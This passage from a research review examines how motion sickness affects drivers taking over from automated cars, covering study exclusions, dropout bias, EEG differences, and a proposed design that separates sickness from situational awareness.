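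The second experiment tested actual takeovers. On a test track, 33 people rode in a car that appeared to drive itself while a human secretly controlled it. *Still fit to drive?* (2024), an earlier report on this experiment, reports that each person took part both with and without carsickness, in random order. In each condition, they responded to four takeover requests and then had to brake in an emergency, brake to a target, or steer through a slalom at a free or fixed speed. When carsick, they found the takeovers more critical and more demanding, but their driving did not differ significantly between conditions.

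An experiment with 33 people has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If the difference in a person's braking times had a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, the smallest delay the experiment could reliably detect would be about 0.1 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels three metres in that time. The result therefore makes a large effect on braking or steering unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Taking control may also have reduced the motion sickness. In Metzulat and colleagues' survey, 54 per cent of people who had been carsick said that becoming the driver had helped.

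These tasks required little understanding of traffic. Nausea might affect situational awareness more than car control, for instance by discouraging mirror checks, but the experiment did not test this. No published takeover study appears to have measured both sickness and situational awareness with a direct test such as SAGAT, so it is unknown whether sickness lowers awareness after a takeover request, or by how much.

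### Who is left after the exclusions

Researchers have good reasons to exclude people who are prone to motion sickness, as the British trial did. Participants suffer less, more of them finish, and sickness adds less noise to the signals. But the remaining participants are less representative of drivers in general.

In Metzulat and colleagues' survey, the odds of having been carsick were 3.1 times as high for women as for men, and 6.4 times as high for people aged 18 to 30 as for those over 65. With an overall rate of 30 per cent, about 18 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women would have been carsick. Excluding everyone who had ever been carsick from a sample of 50 men and 50 women would therefore leave about 41 men and 30 women. Most studies probably exclude fewer people, but they would still lose more women than men.

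Excluding people prone to motion sickness can also change the EEG of the sample. Wei, Okazaki and colleagues (2019), in *Motion sickness-susceptible participants exposed to coherent rotating dot patterns*, compared people prone to visually induced sickness with people resistant to it. The prone group had an unusually large N2, a negative wave roughly 200 milliseconds after a stimulus, and less synchronised theta rhythms. A classifier trained only on resistant people might therefore work less well for prone people, even when they feel fine.

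Screening does not reliably prevent sickness either. *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* (2025) cites earlier findings that the usual susceptibility questionnaire predicts sickness in normal driving poorly. In its own experiment with 22 people, sickness in a virtual reality headset correlated with sickness in a real car, so a short headset session might work better as a screening test. But past carsickness may be a poor predictor of simulator sickness. Carsickness is least common among older people, yet simulator sickness forced more than a quarter of the older drivers in Wascher, Arnau and colleagues' experiment to stop early.

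Motion sickness can bias a comparison between tasks if participants who become ill drop out. Suppose 30 people read in a real car before a takeover. Six become ill and would have scored 4 out of 10 on SAGAT, while the other 24 score 7. The true average is 6.4, but if the six drop out, the researchers record an average of 7 and underestimate how much reading reduces situational awareness.

Researchers can also exclude situations that cause sickness. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a fixed-base simulator study in which takeover requests occurred only on straight roads, to reduce simulator sickness. Its results may not apply to takeovers on bends.

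### How to separate sickness from awareness

A study could keep people who are prone to motion sickness in its sample and have participants rate their sickness every minute, including just before each takeover request. Self-ratings suit sickness better than situational awareness because people know when they feel sick. A single rating at the end of the drive would not be enough. Reinhard, Kleer and Dreßler (2018) found that sickness was associated with braking reaction time in a moving simulator, and more strongly in later drives.

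Each person would also need an EEG and eye-tracking baseline from a smooth stretch of road on the same day. Henry and colleagues compared their slalom recordings with such a baseline. This comparison helps remove the effects of ordinary car movement and stable differences between people. To account for drowsiness, each participant should take a smooth ride and a winding ride of equal length, in random order, while doing the same non-driving task.

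If the researchers then asked SAGAT questions after each takeover request, they could split the change in a signal into two parts:

total change = direct effect of sickness + effect through awareness

Suppose that when people are sick, their alpha power is 30 per cent above baseline and their SAGAT scores are two points lower. To separate awareness from sickness, the researchers compare takeovers in which the same person felt equally sick but answered different numbers of questions correctly. If each lost point goes with a 5 per cent rise in alpha power, lower awareness accounts for about 10 of the 30 percentage points. The remaining 20 are a direct effect of sickness, which a system would have to correct for.

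Errors in the SAGAT scores would distort this split. If only half of the variation in a person's scores reflected real differences in awareness, the 5 per cent would shrink to about 2.5. The researchers would then attribute 25 percentage points to sickness instead of 20, and the system's correction would hide part of a real loss of awareness.

The test-track experiment with 33 people already had one condition with motion sickness and one without. Experimenters could add SAGAT by having the hidden driver take back control a few seconds after a takeover request while they cover the participant's view and ask about staged traffic. Participants would have to rate their sickness before their view is covered, because losing sight of the road can make people feel worse.
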